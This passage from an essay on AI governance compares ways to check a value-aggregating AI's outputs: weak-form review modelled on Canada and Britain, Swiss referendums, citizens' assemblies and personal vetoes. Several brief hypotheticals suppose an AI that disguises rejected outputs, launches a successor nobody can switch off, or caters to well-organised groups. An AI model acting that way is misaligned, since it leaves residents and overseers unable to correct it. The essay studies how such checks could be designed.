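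Tushnet starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about rights. A legislature that rejects a judge's reading of free expression may have a different reasonable reading, and weak-form review lets it act on its own reading quickly. In *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008), he also argues that judges without the last word can be bolder. If a court's orders are final, its judges may hesitate to recognise a right to housing, since a mistake could upset the national budget. They have less to fear if politicians can respond to the ruling.

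The ability to object without having the last word is attractive in a reviewer of AI. A Last Judge who has doubts must either ignore them or reject an entire future, whereas a reviewer who can only object could speak up at the first sign of trouble. Such a reviewer would raise more false alarms, but each would do less harm.

Tushnet also doubted that weak-form review would stay balanced. He thought politicians might come to treat every ruling as final or get used to ignoring rulings, and Canada's politicians have now done something close to both.

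### Deference, then defiance

Quebec didn't accept the 1982 constitution, and until 1985 it protested by attaching the clause to every law it passed. Mach (2026) recounts in *SCC rules Quebec's Bill 21 is valid, legislatures face few limits* that provinces used the clause only a handful of times over the next three decades, and that the federal parliament has never used it. The clause is nicknamed the "nuclear option" (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Notwithstanding Clause*). Most governments feared the scorn they would face for using it, so in practice Canadian judges had nearly the last word. That record should disappoint people who prefer weak-form review because it leaves decisions to voters.

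Ministers may often have agreed with the judges, even though the British figures also look like deference. They also faced outside pressure, because the UK has to carry out rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and someone who wins a declaration but gets no remedy can take the complaint there. A reviewer of a town's AI would probably have no such court backing it, so the British success rate is a poor guide to how often the town would act on the reviewer's objections.

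From 2018, Canadian provinces used the clause much more often. Quebec, Ontario, Alberta and Saskatchewan have used it for laws that stop education workers from striking, restrict gender-affirming health care for young people, or require a parent's consent before a school uses a student's preferred pronouns. The wording of section 33 stayed the same, but politicians expected to suffer less for using it.

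Public anger still stops some of these laws. In 2022 Ontario introduced a bill that forced education workers back to work, but withdrew it after large protests, according to LEAF's *The “Notwithstanding Clause”* (2025), an information sheet from a Canadian women's rights group. Quebec's legislature, by contrast, has renewed the clause for Bill 21 once, and Double Aspect notes that voters re-elected the government that had used it. The education workers had unions that could threaten a wider strike, while Muslim women who want to teach in headscarves are a small group with little power to cause disruption. Public objection may therefore do the least for the people who most need it. LEAF's *Supreme Court of Canada gives green light to governments* (2026) similarly criticizes the ruling for leaving governments free to pass discriminatory laws.

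For a value-aggregating AI, a hostile majority is a bigger worry than a timid assembly. Weak-form review is better at correcting oversights than at restraining such a majority. Suppose 90 of the river town's residents mildly dislike seeing religious dress at the town hall. The AI counts everyone correctly and bars the 10 who wear it from working there. An assembly elected by the same 90 will probably keep the ban, whatever a reviewer writes. If the AI had instead failed to survey the 10, or had mistaken indifference for dislike, the assembly would have much less reason to defend the ban.

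### A written objection and a deadline

Neither country requires politicians to answer a ruling properly. A Canadian legislature has to say that it is setting rights aside, but not why, and a British government can consider a declaration for years. A town that wanted more from its AI's reviewer could adopt four rules:

1. Within six months of a complaint, the reviewer publishes a short finding that names the output, the people it harms and the reasons.
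2. The elected assembly has six months to withdraw the output or vote to keep it, and must answer the reviewer's reasons in public.
3. If the assembly doesn't answer in time, the output lapses.
4. A vote to keep the output expires after a fixed term that includes an election, unless the new assembly votes to renew it.

The reviewer needs a deadline. A final ruling on Quebec's Bill 21 took more than seven years. The first declaration ran out in 2024, so the legislature renewed the declaration before the Supreme Court had ruled.

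The finding should be short for a similar reason. The four opinions on Bill 21 run to 955 paragraphs and, by Double Aspect's estimate, well over 110,000 words, which hardly any voter will read. Members of the assembly should write their own answer, because the AI could produce a thousand plausible pages overnight and make the problem of length even worse. The French king could delay a decree by saying only that he would examine it, which gave the deputies nothing to correct. A reviewer's reasons would show engineers what to fix. They would also show the AI how to disguise the same output next time, but residents could read the reasons too and might recognise the disguised output.

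The second rule would bar the assembly from overriding an objection before anyone has made it. Wagner's reading of the Canadian clause allows such advance overrides, which let people rely on a law while a slow case goes through the courts. But with a six-month deadline, that advantage is small. An assembly that could protect outputs in advance might also attach the same sentence to all of them, as Quebec did with its laws until 1985, and the public would then learn nothing from its votes.

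The third rule reverses the British default. Delay would now favour the people who complained, so the assembly couldn't defeat an awkward finding by ignoring it. But the rule would also let the reviewer block good outputs by raising more objections than the assembly could answer. If the AI made 1,000 decisions a year and one in a hundred was bad, a reviewer who objected to 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones would produce about 200 findings a year. The assembly would have to answer about four a week and would soon stop reading them. A limit of perhaps twenty a year would make the reviewer choose the worst cases.

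The value of the fourth rule depends on whether politicians renew out of habit. If a vote to keep an output lasts *T* years and each renewal succeeds with probability *r*, the output survives for an average of *T* / (1 − *r*) years. With a five-year term, the average is ten years if renewal has an even chance and fifty if nine renewals in ten succeed. A two-year term would cut these averages to four and twenty years, but it might also make renewal more routine, and some renewals would come before the next election.

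The earlier algebra shows when such a system is better than an absolute veto. Suppose the error rates are the same, a bad output does 100 units of harm, and a good one brings 10 units of benefit, with both spread evenly over ten years. The reviewer's finding and the assembly's answer together take a year, and each answer places a burden on the assembly equal to half a unit. Of the outputs the reviewer objects to, the assembly withdraws 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Even without counting any later expiry, the review prevents 0.43 units of harm per output, against 0.19 units of lost benefit and assembly burden, for a net gain of 0.24. An absolute veto held by the same reviewer produces a net loss of 1.2 units per output because it blocks so many good outputs.

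The result depends heavily on whether the assembly acts in good faith. If it withdraws fewer than about 27% of the bad outputs the reviewer identified, the review does more harm than it prevents, at least until some of the overrides expire.

### When nothing is left to reconsider

In this design, the reviewer and the assembly act only after an output has taken effect. That is tolerable for a rule about clothing at the town hall, which the assembly can quickly repeal. But if the AI starts a successor that nobody can switch off, the assembly may fully agree with the reviewer's finding six months later and still be unable to reverse the output. In the same example, if a disaster does 10,000 units of harm at once, the review is slightly worse than no review, losing 0.2 units per output, whereas an absolute veto gains 78.

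The town could hold back irreversible outputs until the assembly had answered the objection, which would then work as a suspensive veto. The first vote to override it would be final, since an expiry date has no effect once the successor is running, so the AI would need to persuade the members only once. If the assembly still withdrew only 60% of the outputs that deserved it, the review would prevent 48 units of harm per output, compared with 80 under an absolute veto.

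Many outputs are only partly reversible, because people can repeal the rule but not undo its effects. In December 2004, the UK's highest court declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial violated their rights. Parliament replaced the law the following March, so the ministry counts the case as resolved, but most of the men stayed in detention until then. No ruling could give them back that time, or restore the years lost by someone who gave up training as a teacher in Quebec in 2019. When harm builds up quickly, the reviewer should be able to ask for a pause of a few weeks while the assembly holds an urgent vote.

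An output can also be harmless in itself but prevent anyone from reconsidering it. If the AI proposes to postpone the town's election, an override could come up for renewal before a new assembly has been elected to vote on it. Canadian legislatures cannot use the clause to override the right to vote or the five-year limit on their terms. A town should similarly bar its assembly from overriding an objection to any output that would weaken elections or the review itself.

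An output can also become irreversible over time. Suppose the assembly overrides the reviewer's objection and lets the AI take over the pumps, but the override expires after five years. If the town has scrapped the old controls by then, letting the override lapse would flood the streets, so every future assembly will renew it.

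## Could the public hold the veto itself?

An elected assembly may ignore a reviewer who defends an unpopular minority, while a committee with the final veto has to explain who gave it that right. Residents could avoid both problems by holding the veto themselves. They might vote on the AI's outputs, let a randomly chosen group of residents decide for them, or each refuse whatever the AI proposes to do to them.

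### Fifty thousand signatures

Swiss citizens have been able to veto ordinary laws since 1874. After parliament publishes a law, its opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures, about one for every 180 residents. If they succeed, the law can take effect only if a majority of those voting approve it in a national vote. Eight of the 26 cantons acting together can also demand a vote. The Swiss call this an optional referendum because a vote is held only if someone demands it. Voters can stop the law but can't rewrite it, so their power is a veto in the sense used here.

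Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a factsheet from the Swiss parliament's staff, counts how often this happened in four recent parliamentary terms.

| Term | Laws and decisions open to challenge | Put to a vote | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 241 | 7 | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 247 | 12 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 204 | 12 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 244 | 21 | 8 |
| Total | 936 | 52 | 18 |

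Voters therefore decided on 5.6% of what they could have challenged and rejected 1.9%. Opponents try more often than the table shows. *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)* (Bühlmann, 2024) describes three campaigns against tax treaties in 2012 that each fell fewer than 3,200 signatures short. When a vote takes place, parliament usually wins. For instance, *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export* (Le News, 2026) reports that 54.3% of voters backed looser rules for arms exports on 29 November 2026.

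The waiting period before a law takes effect probably helps its opponents. International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level* quotes the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, as finding that voters are more willing to oppose a law before it takes effect than after they have seen it applied. For the same reason, a public veto over an AI would probably produce more false alarms about unfamiliar outputs.

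In an emergency, the Swiss parliament can put a law into force at once. If the law is meant to last more than a year and opponents collect enough signatures, it lapses after a year unless voters have approved it by then. In the 1930s parliament often used a looser version of this rule to avoid referendums, and voters tightened it in 1949. A town could copy the present rule by letting its AI open the floodgates at once and holding the vote later, though the vote couldn't restore anything the AI had already destroyed.

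### What the threat does to a law

The referendum has most of its effect before anyone signs a petition. In *Consensus Democracy*, Linder and Mueller (2021) recount how Catholic conservatives, a permanent minority in parliament, used it after 1874 to defeat one government project after another. In 1891 the governing Radicals gave them a seat in the cabinet, hoping for peace.

Swiss ministers now try to settle such fights while drafting a bill. They put representatives of the affected groups on the drafting committee, then send the draft to the cantons, parties and associations. Each group can say what would make it support or fight the bill, and officials try to keep only the parts with enough support. Leuzinger compares the referendum to the sword of Damocles, which works without being used, in *Threat of referendum ‘sword’ keeps politicians in check*.

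If the threat fails, a rejection can still lead to a better law. In March 2021, nearly two-thirds of voters rejected a law on electronic identity cards, mainly because private companies would have issued them. Swissinfo (2025) reports that members of parliament from all camps then called for a state-issued card that would collect less data and store it in a decentralised way. The Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025) records that voters approved the new law in September 2025 with 50.39% on a turnout of 49.55%. Parliament knew what to change because people had spent months arguing about the reasons for rejecting the first law, which the ballot did not record.

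This bargaining favours whoever can credibly threaten to collect 50,000 signatures. Swissinfo's *Switzerland's referendum habit* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times article, quotes a retired politician as saying that "one million francs can buy 100,000 signatures". In January 2026, police searched firms that collect signatures for money, after the authorities found forgeries. An AI that could predict which groups were able to organise a petition would have a reason to satisfy those groups and ignore the rest. Its proposals would then increasingly favour the wishes of the best-organised groups over the residents' combined values, even if nobody ever signed a petition.

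A public veto could also require too many votes. Swiss voters had about three optional referendums a year over the four terms in the table. If an AI made 1,000 decisions a year and people challenged the same share as in Switzerland, there would be 56 votes a year. Switzerland limits the number by requiring important rules to be laws but allowing lesser ones to be ordinances, which voters can't challenge by optional referendum. Parliament decides which rules are important. A town could make a similar distinction, but it shouldn't let the AI decide which of its own outputs are too minor for a vote.

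### Asking people twice

When an AI acts on people's stated preferences, a referendum mostly checks whether the AI has measured them accurately. The vote can seem redundant if the AI has already counted everyone's wishes, but it could reveal that a telephone survey missed 12 residents, or that people who liked the idea of a levee dislike the one proposed because of its price and its location behind their houses.

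A public veto can also replace the counting rule without anyone deciding that it should. In the river town, the Borda count picks the levee, although 55 of the 100 residents rank the dam first. Suppose the AI proposes the levee and the residents vote yes or no. If a no means that nothing gets built, all 100 may vote yes. But if the 55 expect the AI to offer the dam next, they can vote the levee down, and the town ends up with majority rule. A Borda count chosen to protect the other 45 would then no longer protect them.

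The vote adds much more when the AI acts on extrapolated wishes. If it proposes the levee because it predicts that six of the dam's supporters would switch once they knew the facts, a referendum gives them a chance to learn the facts and then say what they want, much as a year's delay did in the earlier example. If they do switch, the AI has their actual consent instead of a prediction of it.

An AI can only win a popular vote with reasons that people can absorb during a campaign. The vote therefore limits what Yudkowsky calls the distance between an extrapolated wish and the voters as they are today. Voters would approve a correction about levees but reject nearly anything that rests on a thousand years of imagined thought. Defenders of CEV could rightly object that the voters of 1800 would have stopped abolition too, so a town that wants an AI to lead it well beyond its present opinions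 should not give those opinions a veto. But a town that mainly fears an AI will misread its wishes loses little by insisting on a vote.

### A panel drawn by lot

Most voters have little time to study an AI's plans. A citizens' assembly gives the job to a small group of people picked at random, who hear experts, discuss the question and vote on recommendations.

In 2004, British Columbia picked one man and one woman from each of its 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members, and asked these 160 people whether the province should change its voting system. They spent several weekends learning how other systems work, held about 50 public hearings, and in the autumn voted 146 to 7 for a system in which voters rank candidates. In a referendum the next year, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, but the government had required 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

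A Supreme Court judge chaired Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018, and a polling company recruited its 99 members to match the population by age, sex, region and social class. The members spent five weekends on the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, within time limits. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The two questions weren't identical, but the result suggests that the assembly had come close to what the country would accept. Early in 2018, the organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through friends and relatives instead of by lottery, but those seven had joined after the assembly's vote on abortion.

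Several assemblies have recently discussed AI itself. In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, 78 residents met on eight days between April and June 2026 (Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*). In Snohomish County, near Seattle, 29 residents spent about 40 hours that spring drawing up recommendations on how the county should use AI (Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). French-speaking Switzerland held an assembly in November 2025 (EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*). All three gave advice, so they provide little evidence of how members would behave if they could stop a system outright. A 2026 report proposes a permanent assembly in Britain (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*), but that assembly too would recommend policies, not block outputs.

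People chosen by lot have advantages as veto-holders. Their careers don't depend on the AI's developer or on the majority party. A landowner who wants to bribe the panel can't start until the draw, and then has to win over dozens of people. If each panel serves only once, its members are also less likely to start approving decisions out of habit.

Choosing members by lot gives less protection against the AI. If the AI already talks to every resident each day, it has influenced the members before they are drawn. Because the members change, a new panel also won't remember the flaws that earlier panels found. The earlier figure of a 67% chance that a bad output passes within five attempts is too high for a single holder who remembers the flaw, but it could be about right for five panels with different members. Each new panel should therefore read the earlier panels' reasons, and the AI should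 have few chances to try again.

Random panels also vary by chance. If 1% of a city's people belong to a group that a plan would harm, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a panel of 29 has a 75% chance. Organisers can reserve seats for groups they know about, but the AI's plan may harm a group nobody thought of, such as people who depend on one particular well. A small panel also can't reliably settle close questions. If 51% of a large city would prefer the levee once they knew the facts, a panel of 100 that learned those facts would have about a 38% chance of a majority for the dam.

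Most members of a random panel would also lack expertise. In the study of coding agents described earlier, beginners fixed far fewer hidden defects than experienced programmers did. Panel members could judge whether they would want to live with a plan, but they would need help to tell whether it would work as described.

Whoever gives that help has a lot of influence. Organisers usually try to be fair by inviting speakers from both sides. That is harder when one side is an AI whose plan only its own engineers understand. If the AI also writes the briefing, the panel is hardly an independent check. The panel should be able to call its own witnesses and pay engineers to test the AI's claims.

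With those conditions, an assembly can test part of CEV's extrapolation, which neither a referendum nor a single judge can do. CEV is meant to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In an assembly, some real people learn more, deliberate for a few weekends, and then say what they want. Their answers can test only the early part of an extrapolation that covers centuries.

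### What a united majority can do

Referendums and assemblies both decide by majority, so neither will reliably stop a majority from hurting everyone else. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a united 51% who would have the AI hurt the other 49%, even though they don't care much about it. That 51% would win a referendum, and they would probably also be the majority on a random panel.

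The obvious repairs create new problems. Settling disagreements by lottery, as one version of CEV does, rewards people who threaten to do the most harm. Another repair is to rescale everyone's scores so that they vary by the same amount, then add them up. But suppose Bob gives one of *N* possible futures a score of 1 and the rest 0, while everyone else likes about half of them and dislikes the rest. After rescaling, Bob's favourite future scores about √*N* higher than any other, while for everyone else a good future scores only 2 higher than a bad one. Once *N* is above about 2.6 × 10²⁰, Bob outvotes 8 billion people. A powerful AI could probably distinguish more futures than that, since moving one tree makes a different future.

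A third idea is to allow only changes that make nobody worse off. But among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does will make somebody worse off, and so will doing nothing. The rule would therefore forbid every option.

The LessWrong post argues that these failures all occur because an ordinary person, whom it calls Steve, has no real say over what an AI that does what a group wants will want to happen to him. A list of protected rights may not save Steve from a hostile AI, because a clever AI will look for ways around the list. If Steve is unselfish, the AI could also hurt him by harming whatever he cares about. The post therefore demands that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts in the first place.

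### Eight billion vetoes

A personal veto is the simplest way to give people some of that influence. It works well when the AI can leave one person alone without changing much for anyone else. If each of the 10 residents whose religious dress kept them out of the town hall could veto rules about their own clothes, that ban would fail, whatever the assembly or the other 90 thought.

It works terribly for a general plan. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of blocking a plan, about 8,000 people would block it on average. The chance that nobody would is

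(1 − 10⁻⁶)^(8,000,000,000) ≈ *e*⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁴⁷⁴

If everyone held a veto, a plan would have a 50% chance of passing only if each person blocked about one plan in 11.5 billion. The Polish Sejm came to a halt with about 170 veto-holders. But if a plan concerned only 50 people and only they could veto it, it would pass 99.995% of the time if each of them blocked one plan in a million.

The effect of a personal veto therefore depends on who counts as concerned. A dam concerns the 45 residents whose land it would flood, the farmers downstream who would lose their water, and arguably anyone who pays for it. Under a broad definition, vetoes would stop nearly everything, while a narrow one would let a hostile AI harm people through outputs that don't officially concern them. A personal veto also falls short of what the post requires, because it blocks particular outputs but leaves the AI's aims unchanged,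 and a person can use it only against harm they notice in time.

### Who reads the book?

Personal vetoes can conflict with unanimous wishes even when everyone knows exactly what belongs to whom. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970). His example has two men, one prudish and one lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes.

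| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd, while Lewd would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it.

Suppose an AI has to rank the three outcomes and gives each man control over his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". That puts Lewd first, nobody second and Prude last. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so an AI that respects unanimous wishes must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is then circular, so whichever outcome the AI picks, another one ranks above it.

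Sen showed that the problem is general. Suppose a rule must work for any preferences people might have and must follow any unanimous preference between two options. If it also lets at least two people each settle even one choice of their own, there will sometimes be no best option. More data about the two men would not help, because the AI already has their complete preferences.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a standard reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that rights shouldn't help to rank outcomes. People use their rights first, which rules some outcomes out, and society then chooses among what is left. Prude declines to read the book, Lewd decides to read it, and the AI has nothing left to decide. This breaks the circle, but both men would prefer that Prude read the book instead of Lewd. An AI built this way would sometimes have to turn down a change that everyone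 wanted. That seems acceptable in this case, since it mostly sets aside each man's wishes about what the other should read.

Nozick's order only works if somebody has already settled what belongs to each person, which is easy to do for a book but hard for a river. A landowner can claim a veto over building a dam because it affects her field, and her neighbour on the bank can claim one over not building it because that affects his life. If both hold a veto, the town may neither build the dam nor leave the river as it is.
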